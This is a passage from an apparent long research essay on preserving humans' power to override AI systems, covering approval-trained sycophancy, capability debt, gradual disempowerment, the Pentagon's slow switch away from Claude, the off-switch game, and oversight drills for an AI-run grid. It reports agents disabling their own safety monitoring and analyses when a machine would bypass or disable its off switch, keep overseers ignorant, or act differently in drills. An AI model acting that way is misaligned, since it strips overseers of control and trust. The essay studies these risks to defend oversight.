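This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers train a system to win approval and approval no longer depends on whether the work is good.

A hypothetical example shows how the training signal could go wrong. Suppose alert users approve 80% of sound plans and 10% of flawed ones, while tired users approve 85% of both. A confident summary raises approval by ten percentage points in every case. If all users are alert, the approval rate is 70 points higher for sound plans than for flawed ones. If nine in ten users are tired, the difference is only seven points, so the developer would reward confident summaries more than sound plans.

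Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi present the loop as a possibility and give no case in which anyone has observed all of it. Their evidence is for separate parts, such as research showing that people prefer and trust chatbots that agree with them too readily. Developers can also weaken the loop by using signals that don't depend on anyone staying alert, such as whether a program passes its tests. The danger is therefore greater in work such as planning or giving advice, where results are harder to check.

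Some developers now train their systems partly on feedback from other AI systems. This lets them rely less on tired users, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi object that it also makes it harder for people to correct mistakes through their feedback.

### Whether people will adapt

One objection is that people will get used to working with agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, so the problems researchers see today may be temporary.

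*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* gives three replies. First, a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions they have to authorise, often partway through a long plan. Second, people already report that they find it hard to stay attentive, and a study of brain activity found weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with AI. Third, agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them. The paper cites research in which training models to reason better also made them more likely to make up tools or misuse real ones.

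The first reply is the strongest. The second is weak because self-reports do not measure performance, and brain activity during essay writing is a poor indicator of whether someone can supervise an agent. The third shows that adapting is difficult, but people might manage it if the pace of change slowed.

In Anthropic's data, experienced users supervise the agent differently from beginners, which suggests that people adapt, but it is less clear that they adapt in ways that catch more errors. To learn how far to trust a system, people need to find out when they have trusted it too much. A driver who follows bad directions from a satnav usually discovers the mistake within minutes, but a doctor who misses an adenoma may never hear about it. When 910 of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, nothing happened. Users do notice that approving requests is tedious, and the easiest way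 to adapt is to approve them faster. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi therefore propose, among other remedies, planting known errors to see whether overseers catch them.

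## How a society can lose the power to stop systems it depends on

Anthropic's testers could have refused the dangerous commands without losing anything. But an institution that runs its payments, hospitals or air defences on AI may notice a fault, have the legal right to switch the system off and have a working switch, and still leave the system running because stopping it would do more harm than the fault.

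A society can lose the power to stop an automated system when whatever would replace it disappears, even if no one disables a control or repeals a law. The staff who did the work by hand retire, the old software no longer runs on current computers, and rival suppliers close. The firms that printed the paper forms or made the spare parts lose their only customer and stop producing them.

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) uses the term "capability debt" for the loss of people who can maintain a system. An organisation that replaces staff with AI sees the savings at once, but may not notice the loss until the AI fails.

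### What a one-week shutdown costs

Imagine a regional agency whose AI system handles 10,000 welfare payments a week. At first, its staff could make all the payments by hand if they had to. Over the years the agency cuts jobs, until the remaining staff could make only 2,000. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

If the agency switches the system off for a week, the staff make the most urgent payments first, so the early job cuts do little harm. The first 2,000 people to miss a payment lose about €50 each by waiting a week. The next 2,000 people lose €200 each, the 2,000 after them €500, and the 2,000 after that €1,250, because they can't pay the rent or buy medicine.

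| Payments staff can make by hand | People left unpaid | Cost of a one-week shutdown | Chance of a fault at which stopping is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | €0 | Any |
| 80% | 2,000 | €0.1 million | 2% |
| 60% | 4,000 | €0.5 million | 10% |
| 40% | 6,000 | €1.5 million | 30% |
| 20% | 8,000 | €4 million | 80% |

The last column assumes that a real fault would do €5 million of harm in a week, perhaps by sending money to the wrong accounts, and that a shutdown would prevent all of it. A shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of a fault, multiplied by €5 million, is more than its cost.

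At first the agency can stop the system on a hunch that something is wrong, but by the end it has to be 80% sure and has fewer people who could find out whether it is.

The agency's threats become less credible too. Suppose it wants to inspect the system, values the inspection at €1 million, and threatens to suspend the system for a week if the supplier refuses. While staff can still make 60% of the payments without the system, a suspension would cost the agency €0.5 million, so the supplier has good reason to believe the threat. Once staff can make only 40%, a suspension would cost €1.5 million, and the supplier can refuse because it knows this is more than the inspection is worth. The agency might still suspend the system at a loss to show other suppliers that it is serious, but it could not afford to do so often.

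Reversing the cuts is slow. If it takes a year to train enough people to handle another 20% of the payments, going from 20% back to 100% takes four years. Meanwhile, the agency pays for both the AI system and a growing staff who have nothing urgent to do on most days.

### Small decisions that add up

Each cut can look sensible to the manager who makes it. Suppose each saves €2 million a year in wages, and the agency expects a week-long shutdown once every ten years. Even the last and most harmful cut adds only €2.5 million to the cost of a shutdown, or €250,000 a year on average, so it seems to save eight times as much as it costs.

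That sum leaves out longer shutdowns and the agency's weaker position with its supplier. It may also rely on help from elsewhere. If ten agencies each have enough staff to make all their payments by hand, one can cut that staff to 20% and borrow people from the other nine in an emergency. If all ten make the same cut, they have enough staff between them for only two agencies, and a fault in software they share could stop all ten at once.

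*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar process across whole economies, which it calls "erosion of control". AI starts by writing emails and handling paperwork, then runs projects, departments and supply chains. Firms that refuse to use it fall behind. Business speeds up until only more AI can keep pace, and people lose the skills needed to take back control. Eventually, switching the systems off would destroy people's livelihoods. Armed forces are under similar pressure, because a country that gave up military AI while its rivals kept it would be weaker than them. People hand control to AI through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", without intending to give it up.

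The passage is short and offers no data. It compares AI to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. But grid operators who run short of electricity can disconnect one district at a time, and hospitals keep generators. These measures make partial shutdowns bearable, even though people depend on electricity as much as ever. A partial shutdown of an AI system could be bearable too, if its owners could stop part of it and had a backup for the most urgent work.

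### Seven months to replace one supplier

A government may need months to stop using an AI system that its staff have come to rely on. In February 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, after the company refused to let the military use its AI model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. He gave the Pentagon six months because Anthropic was one of the few AI companies cleared for classified work, Fortune (2026) reported. A week later, according to Fortune, the military was still using Claude in the war with Iran.

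Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explained that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. The military also had to rework and recertify other systems, and the trade publication Capacity reported that the replacement could take 18 months. Air Force Times (2026) found that some users were delaying the switch, while others were preparing to go back to Claude because they expected the dispute to be settled.

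By September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). It had stopped using Claude by early October, a little over seven months after the order. *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) reported that this was more than a month past the deadline. The South Korean news site iNews24, citing the BBC, attributed the delay to the number of systems that had Claude built into them.

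Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that, before the order, an official conceded that the military would find it hard to replace Claude quickly. That admission should have made the threat to cut off Anthropic less credible. The government still carried it out, though its dependence on Claude made stopping slow and expensive.

The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from OpenAI and Google, and did not go back to doing the work by hand. A second supplier helps in much the same way as the spare staff in the payments example, by making it easier to stop using the first supplier. Competition can therefore protect an institution from depending on one company. It gives much less protection if all the suppliers' models share a flaw, or if the institution wants to stop using AI for a task altogether, which the Pentagon did not have to do.

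### Why institutions might stop serving people

The payments agency at least wanted to protect the people it paid. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions may lose their reasons for serving people at all. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
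2. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some institutions already reward things that are bad for people, and AI may be better than people at earning those rewards.
5. Problems in one system spread to the others.
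6. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect what happens. In the extreme case, they can't even secure what they need to live.

Step 2 matters most. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook their unintended influence because they have never lived without it.

Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, and for more than a century roughly 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. If AI takes over the work, that money will no longer go mainly to workers. People may also stop learning a skill years before AI can replace it, because they expect the training to be wasted. The people currently operating an override could then have no trained successors.

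Governments need people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator relies on police officers who could refuse an order. A government that was funded by taxes on AI companies and used machines to keep order could ignore its citizens with less risk.

The closest comparison is with "rentier states", which live mainly on oil or other resources and depend less on taxing their people. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax AI, uses this comparison to argue that governments should pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It goes too far in claiming that most citizens of states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both are high-income countries whose citizens have limited political power. They look more like the milder outcome that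 Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment", in which people may live well but lose influence. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a government's source of income does not alone determine how it treats people.

Culture has had a similar safeguard, because communities that adopted ruinous beliefs tended to fail, and the beliefs often died with them. If AI systems could create ideas and spread them among themselves, a harmful idea could survive without a healthy human community to support it.

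Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy state may not be able to correct a failing economy, or the reverse, because harm in one can spread to the other. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on advertising and on lobbying for looser rules, which helps them automate more. Even a well-meant remedy can move the problem from the economy to the state. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they then depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

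A society could begin to lose this power before AI replaces many workers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI. If those teams win but their work reflects human values less well, people could lose influence while employment figures hardly change.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, limiting what AI may decide or own, and strengthening democracy. They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more it costs them. A country that adopts such limits alone may also fall behind the others. They write that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the loss of human influence.

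### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, objects that people would still own the machines. AI systems need not earn wages, so the income from their work would go to their owners, and governments could tax whatever the AI did earn. On this view, a small group becomes very powerful, but humanity does not lose control. The notes estimate that an outcome where everyone loses power, even though AI reliably does what people want, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what people want.

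Owning capital may not be enough to keep power. Kulveit and colleagues cite English landowners, who were rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. However, one critic makes the good point that the heads of a few governments and AI companies would have strong reasons to protect themselves, and few enough rivals to reach an agreement with.

If only a few dozen people can stop a system that harms millions, most of society has already lost the power to override it.

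*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, questions whether humans were ever in control. It argues that any individual would be helpless if the rest of society united against them, but that people hardly ever collude on that scale. It predicts that AI systems in China and America will be no better at colluding, and that there will be "checks and balances forever".

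Kulveit and colleagues describe a process driven by competition, so having many rival companies and countries could make it faster. The objection would be a good answer to a theory about AI systems plotting together.

### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the paper for including only the feedback that makes matters worse and largely leaving out the strikes, protests and political movements that disruptive technology has provoked before. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Stronger labour protections in the European Union might also soften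 the effects there.

People would probably resist, but they might not succeed. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI could remove that need.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a corporate form for AI agents, responds to the objection about disempowerment by arguing that the money from automation will go somewhere and that some safeguards will have to be political. Voters can still elect a government that requires hospitals or payment agencies to keep a manual backup. But this remedy fails if, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, elections continue but lose their effect. Laws requiring backups would therefore have to pass while governments still need their voters' work and taxes.

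### How much time institutions have

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. They see institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention.

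If they are right, institutions have time to decide which manual skills and alternative suppliers to keep. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also expresses hope that people will be able to deal with problems as they appear, with help from AI.

But slow change is dangerous too. If the payments agency took forty years to cut its staff, few employees would see the whole decline, and the first cut would add only €0.1 million to the cost of a shutdown. By the time the cost became alarming, the people who could train replacements might have retired.

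Dependence can also develop quickly in a large, cautious organisation. The Pentagon signed its contract with Anthropic in the summer of 2025, and the following February an official said that Claude would be hard to replace. This is only one case, and the difficulty was partly that rival models were behind in specialised government uses, but it suggests that slow adoption across society won't protect every institution.

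### When depending on AI is an improvement

Some critics doubt that handing over decisions is a loss. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes people as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argues that refusing to give control to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Kapoor and colleagues criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Making people drive just to preserve their skill would cause more deaths, and anyone who proposes keeping manual capacity has to justify harms of this kind.

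In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) writes that people would lose something essential even if AI always acted in their interests. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot make them well. People could either decide for themselves and do worse, or submit to the AI's decisions. Krook holds that no reward can make up for losing autonomy, but he assumes this from the start, so it won't persuade anyone who would accept the trade.

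People already leave many decisions to doctors and pilots without feeling less free, largely because they can choose another doctor or decline to fly. Relying on a better system need not be a loss if people can bear the consequences of withdrawing from it. The payments agency could reasonably use AI for every payment if it kept enough staff or a backup system to get through a shutdown.

### What has happened so far

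Some evidence supports the early steps. Institutions have become dependent on AI suppliers and found that leaving them is slow, and organisations lost rare skills long before AI. The later steps are a forecast. AI has not replaced most human labour in any country, and tax revenue from AI has not yet led any government to stop listening to its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching for such changes by tracking, for example, AI's share of GDP, its share of major corporate decisions, and the complexity of new laws. These measures would show how far AI had spread, but not how much harm stopping its use would cause. A hospital and a warehouse could each delegate 90% of their decisions to AI, but losing it for a week could do more harm at the hospital, where patients might die.

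No one has observed people overseeing AI across generations. Widespread use of AI chatbots began only in late 2022, about four years ago.

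## How AI differs from a dam or a waste repository

Since nobody has overseen AI across generations, the longest-running evidence comes from flood barriers, shrines, mines and nuclear waste. Only some of it applies to AI. A dam stays much the same for decades, has no influence over the people who operate it, and works in ways that a trained engineer could in principle follow. AI can differ in all three respects. But unlike a dam, AI could also help preserve knowledge.

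### A new model every few months

A storm surge barrier keeps its controls for 10 to 15 years, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. If a hospital changed models every six months, someone who oversaw its AI for seven years would go through 14 changes.

AI systems are replaced often, so staff regularly practise testing a new system, deciding how far to trust it, and going back to the old one if it performs poorly. This practice makes that part of the job easier to preserve.

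An overseer's knowledge of any one model soon goes out of date. Suppose a new model arrives every six months, and 70% (an invented figure) of what an overseer knows about one model's mistakes still applies to the next. After two years, or four changes, only 24% still applies (0.7^4).

A model's rare mistakes are the hardest for people to learn to spot. A doctor who checks 100 AI reports a week sees about 2,600 in the six months before the next model arrives. If the model makes a particular dangerous mistake once in 1,000 reports, the doctor will probably see it two or three times. If the rate is once in 10,000, the doctor has a 77% chance of never seeing it. A hundred doctors who pooled their records would see about 26 cases, so shared records of mistakes are more useful with AI than at a barrier, but people have to compile them much faster.

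Knowledge of how to do a task without AI stays useful longer than knowledge of a particular AI system. The signs of bleeding in a head scan stay the same when a hospital changes its software, so a radiologist can teach them to trainees throughout a career.

Rapid change also makes it hard to prepare people in advance. Rijkswaterstaat plans its upgrades up to thirty years ahead. By contrast, Lean FRO, which develops a programming language for computer-checked mathematics, switched from yearly to six-month plans in September 2026 because, it said, its field was "changing too quickly to commit to a plan a year ahead". If an agency spent two years training people to oversee a particular model, the model would probably be gone by the time they were ready.

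The controls can change as quickly as the model. After Claude Code switched to auto mode, users who had learned to supervise the agent by approving its actions had to learn another way to supervise it.

### Why a machine might leave its off switch alone

An AI agent might disable its operators' controls to stop them from overriding it, whereas a flood gate may jam but cannot do this. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

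A machine does not need an instinct for self-preservation to resist being switched off. If it has a goal, it will usually do worse at that goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which a machine would have a reason to leave its switch working. In their game, a robot is considering an action but is unsure how good it would be for the person it serves. The robot has three choices:

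- act at once, without giving the person a chance to intervene;
- announce its plan and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If the robot waits for a person who always judges correctly, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 6 on average (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0). The robot does better by waiting, even though it expects the action to be good.

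Real people make mistakes. If the person misjudges actions at a rate e, they stop some good ones and allow some bad ones. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

| How often the person judges wrongly | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once | Better choice for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 2 | Wait |
| 20% | 4 | 2 | Wait |
| 40% | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | Act at once |

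Deferring to a person is worthwhile only while that person is wrong less than 40% of the time. A machine that defers on this basis has less reason to do so as its overseers lose skill. An unskilled crew may operate a flood barrier badly, but the barrier has no goals that could lead it to take the controls away from them.

The limit also becomes stricter as the robot improves. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot should wait for a person's decision only if that person is wrong less often than the robot would be acting on its own. The person's error rate must be below 10% if the robot's planned actions are good 90% of the time, and below 1% if they are good 99% of the time.

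When the stakes are high, a higher error rate in the overseer is acceptable. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −500 with probability 0.01. Acting at once has an expected value of 4.9, while waiting for an overseer who is wrong with probability e has an expected value of 9.9 − 14.9e. The robot should wait if the overseer is wrong less than about a third of the time, because stopping one disaster makes up for many needless interruptions. Overseers who can still recognise a disaster may therefore be worth consulting even if the machine is better at everyday decisions.

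Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove two more general results. If the person never errs, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. But if the robot has no uncertainty about how good the action is, waiting is best only when the person is perfectly rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality.

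Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The toddler should not have an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler would not know when to stop it. If people forget enough about the work they oversee, a machine that reasons this way would have grounds to treat them like the toddler.

### Objections, and deference without conditions

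The game describes a machine that calculates what is best for a person and acts on the result. Developers don't build today's AI agents to reason this way, so the game cannot predict what those agents will do. Even a robot that did would rely on its own estimate of how often its overseers make mistakes, and might bypass capable people because it underrated them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their model can learn about the person's wishes only from whether the person switches it off. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself. The model also covers only one decision, whereas overseers usually deal with a system many times.

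Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is less sure than the evidence warrants produces less value. The loss grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from. Companies that sell AI therefore have a reason to make their products confident, which also makes those products less likely to defer.

A harder objection is that a machine should ignore overseers who are wrong half the time. In the example, deferring to them leaves people worse off, because waiting is worth 1 and acting is worth 2. That would be a good reason to bypass them if the machine's estimates were sound, but one purpose of an override is to protect people when those estimates are wrong. Suppose the machine estimates a 60% chance that an action is good, but the true chance is 30%. Acting at once then loses 4 on average, while waiting for the same overseers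 loses only 2.

Designers could therefore try to build machines that defer to their overseers regardless of how skilled those overseers are. This would lead to worse decisions whenever the machine was right and the people were wrong, but the deference would survive a decline in human skill, which deference based on the off-switch calculation might not.

Building such a machine is difficult. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss an earlier attempt by Soares and colleagues (2015) to adjust a machine's goals so that it would accept being switched off but otherwise behave as before. At best, they could make it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. This protection is fragile, because a small advantage to either option could determine which one the machine chooses. An indifferent machine would also have no reason of its own to repair a broken switch.

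Another problem with unconditional deference is that somebody has to decide whom the machine should obey. A machine that stopped for anyone would also stop for a thief or a toddler. It would have to obey only those with legitimate authority, and people would have to keep the record of who they were up to date as organisations merged and staff changed.

AI's ability to affect its own oversight makes an override harder to preserve and harder to test. A dam's valve opens in a drill for the same physical reasons as in a storm, but an AI system that can tell a drill from real work might behave differently during the drill. A successful drill is therefore weaker evidence that the override will work when people need it.

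### A proof that nobody had read

People may also have to judge work they cannot follow. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), he published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, rather than as an ordinary paper. It was probably longer than all the Lean code people had ever written.

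That is more than a thousand times as long as the code that runs the pumps, valves and doors of the Maeslant barrier. Someone who read 1,000 lines every working day would need about 68 years to finish it.

Yet Lean's users established within a day that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis means what mathematicians take it to mean.
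2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves exactly that statement, and not a similar one.
4. Every step is valid, according to several checking programs that different people wrote in different programming languages.

Two of the checking programs come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that Lean's own checker accepted all 175,187 modules of the code.

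Only the first check required an understanding of number theory. Experts had to vet the statement of the hypothesis, which is tiny compared with the 17-million-line proof. Everyone else could then rely on the proof without reading it.

McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that, even with the AI proof, people still did not know why the Riemann hypothesis was true. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proofs matter because mathematicians can understand them, share the ideas in them, and in principle check them without trusting anyone else. This is a fair complaint about what the proof has taught people so far, but it is no reason to doubt the result, since the checks settle whether it is correct.

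The missing explanation matters for an override because someone adapting a decision to new circumstances needs to know the reasons for it. The iron rods at Dujiangyan also come without an explanation. An operator with a failing system may have only minutes to work out the reasons, whereas mathematicians can spend years working out the ideas behind the proof.

Understanding can also come before checking. Mathematicians had understood a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for about thirty years before AI agents wrote a computer-checked version, which made them more certain of it. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of Claude agents wrote this version in eleven days, using 13 million lines of Lean. If organisations let AI make decisions and leave people to work out the reasons later, people may never do so.

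Most decisions have no checker. Lean can check proofs because mathematicians can state exactly what they want to prove and agree on what makes each step valid. Nobody can define the right treatment for a patient with several illnesses as exactly. The doctor has incomplete facts, the outcome may not be clear for months, and the best choice depends partly on what the patient values.

A checker can still do part of the work, as one did for the Maeslant barrier's control software, but people have to decide whether the statements it tests cover everything that matters.

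*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. If so, AI may improve fastest at tasks where people have the least need to follow its reasoning, because they can test the results. For tasks without a definite test, overseers would still have to follow the reasoning, even as it became longer and more complex.

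Where a checker exists, preservation is much easier. Later generations would need to keep the statement, the proof and the rules for checking it. If the old checkers stopped running, they could write a new one, and several people have already written new checkers. They would not need an expert's feel for the subject to confirm that the result was correct.

### AI as archivist and teacher

AI could help with several problems that have troubled the keepers of dams and repositories. It could search an archive as large as the Maeslant barrier's and explain what it found. It could propose new wording for Sweden's yellow booklet every year, instead of every ten, for people to approve. In a simulator, it could invent combinations of failures that the staff had never considered. An AI tutor would not leave for another job after seven years, although someone would have to transfer its knowledge whenever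 a new model replaced it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, make a much bolder claim. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI could keep an institution faithful to its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their argument has four main steps:

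1. The institution stores its goals in digital minds, which can answer questions about situations that its founders never foresaw. A written text cannot do this.
2. It keeps many copies in different places and corrects any errors, so the stored information does not change.
3. AI systems do the institution's work. Their knowledge of the world has to grow, which might alter their goals, so copies restored to an earlier, tested state supervise them.
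4. The institution is powerful enough to stop anyone from overthrowing it.

The second step has the firmest basis. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of a record, and each has a 1% chance of an error in a particular place, independently of the others. If the institution accepts the majority version, the chance of a wrong answer is about 1 in 100,000. Ise's swordmakers copied from recent copies, which doesn't give this protection.

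Error correction preserves whatever people put into the record, including mistakes and omissions. A stored AI might have been able to explain the Maeslant barrier's unwritten assumptions if the designers had discussed their work with it for long enough. An AI trained only on the surviving documents would have the same gaps as the documents, and might fill them with plausible guesses.

Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of the third step, since nobody yet knows how to reliably give AI the intended goals. They think an institution with enough time and no serious competitors could probably solve this problem, but they cannot rule out every way in which an AI system's goals might drift. They argue only about what would be feasible and leave open whether anyone will do it. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, which summarises a later paper, lists institutions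 enforced by AGI among developments that could have extremely persistent effects, but its author is not very confident that these developments will happen.

Long-lasting institutions might not preserve people's power to override them. Finnveden and colleagues observe that states have often fallen because soldiers or other essential supporters turned against them, and that AI could remove this weakness by doing those people's work. But a soldier's refusal to carry out an order is a kind of override, so people would have one fewer way to stop an institution that no longer needed human staff.

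The paper suggests a way around this, which is to make an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes. Its founders could include a human override among them. AI might then keep the records readable, the controls working and the legal authority intact for centuries. People would still need to know why they might intervene and be able to judge when, and they cannot rely on an AI system for that knowledge if the purpose is to check the AI.

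### Learning to override a system from that system

People who learn how to override an AI system from the system itself can acquire its blind spots. The system can report or correct failures it detects, so people are needed most for those it does not detect, which are also the ones it is least able to teach them about.

In a hypothetical example, an AI system can fail in 20 serious ways but can detect only 15 of them, and it builds a simulator to train its overseers. They learn to catch 90% of the failures they have practised and 20% of the others. The simulator contains only the 15, so they score 90% there and seem well prepared. In real work, the system handles those 15 itself and leaves the overseers the other five, of which they catch only 20%.

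Training from another source would help if it covered some of the missing five. A second AI company's model might cover some, unless it had the same blind spots. An archived version of the first system might also help, as in the proposal that older, tested copies should supervise newer ones. But an old version may share its successor's weaknesses, and it would have no information about any new abilities.

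Circularity does no harm when something outside the system can settle the answer. Sutherland ran his checks of the Riemann proof with Claude Code, so Claude helped check a proof that Claude had helped find. But dozens of people had compiled the proof themselves, and independently written programs had accepted it, so nobody had to take Claude's word for the result. A lesson about when to distrust an AI system has no equivalent test, so people have to compare it with real incidents and with the judgment of someone who has done the work unaided.

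The off-switch game gives one reason for optimism about AI teachers. If better training cut the overseers' error rate from 30% to 10%, the value to the robot of waiting for their decision would rise from 3 to 5. A robot that wanted what was best for people but was unsure what that was would therefore have an incentive to teach its overseers well. But a system with the wrong goals might do better by keeping them ignorant, and overseers who had learned everything from it would have little chance of noticing.

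## Applying the methods to AI oversight

Imagine a regional power grid run by an AI system, which decides how much each power station generates and which lines carry the electricity. Forty operators supervise it. All of them ran the grid by hand before the system arrived, and doing so for a day takes a crew of 12. (The figures for this grid are invented throughout.)

Suppose a control room has 40 operators, all of whom have run the grid by hand. If 8% leave each year and their replacements never practise without AI, about 17 of the original operators remain after ten years (40 × 0.92^10), fewer than 12 after about 14 years, and about 8 after twenty. The control room would still have 40 people in it, so a visitor wouldn't notice the loss. The loss of skill would probably be worse than these figures suggest, because the most experienced operators tend to retire first and the rest would be out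 of practice.

People could not take over everything the grid does, because circuit breakers trip in a fraction of a second and have to stay automatic. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, leaves such instant stabilisation to machines. For other tasks, it accepts more autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. The operators therefore need to be able to take over decisions that unfold over minutes or hours, such as starting a power station or cutting off one district to keep power on in the others.

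### Teaching the reasons through past incidents

To help operators remember why the override exists, the grid company could collect incidents and near misses and replay several to every operator each year. Each replay shows the data the control room had at the time and stops before the outcome. The operator decides whether to step in, gives a reason, and then learns what happened. One replay might cover an incident in which a temperature sensor on a power line got stuck at a normal reading and the AI system kept loading the line until it overheated. Some replays should be cases where stepping in made things worse.

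*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of AI agents that run computer networks, proposes replays of this kind. It also suggests audits in which staff have to reconstruct why a change was made. Since a new model may arrive every few months, the replays should focus on failures that could happen with any model, such as acting on readings from a broken sensor.

The company can test whether the teaching works by describing an unfamiliar incident to operators hired in the past two years. These operators should be able to explain what the system might have got wrong and what would reveal it. Veterans are unsuitable for this test because they may remember the trouble at first hand.

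The most likely failure is that the collection of incidents stops growing. A good AI system produces few incidents, and staff keep quiet about near misses if they expect blame. Ten years later, newcomers could be studying the same six incidents, involving equipment that no longer exists. Sharing incidents with other grids would help, as would promising not to punish people who report their own mistakes.

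### Trying out the records on outsiders

An engineer from a neighbouring grid could try to take over one district in a simulator, using only the written record. The engineer would pass by stabilising the district in the time a real crew would have, perhaps 15 minutes.

AI can help write the record, but the engineer should do the test without an AI assistant. An assistant might fill a gap in the record with a good guess, and then nobody would find the gap. It might also be unavailable in the emergency that the record is for, which is also why the control room needs a paper copy.

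Records are most likely to fail by going out of date as the system changes. If a new model arrives every six months and staff revise the record once a year, the record describes an old model about half the time. The company could prevent this by not switching on a new model until an outsider has passed the test with the updated record. Managers who want the new model would then have a reason to get the record finished.

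### Running the grid without AI

Eight days of unaided operation a year would take about 3.6% of an operator's 220 working days. Across 40 operators, that is 320 days, or about one and a half full-time jobs. A crew of 12 could then run the grid by hand on 26 days a year, roughly once a fortnight. Newcomers would join these crews from the start, so the number of people who had done the work would no longer shrink towards 8. The sessions should be spread over the year, as with other scheduled repetition.

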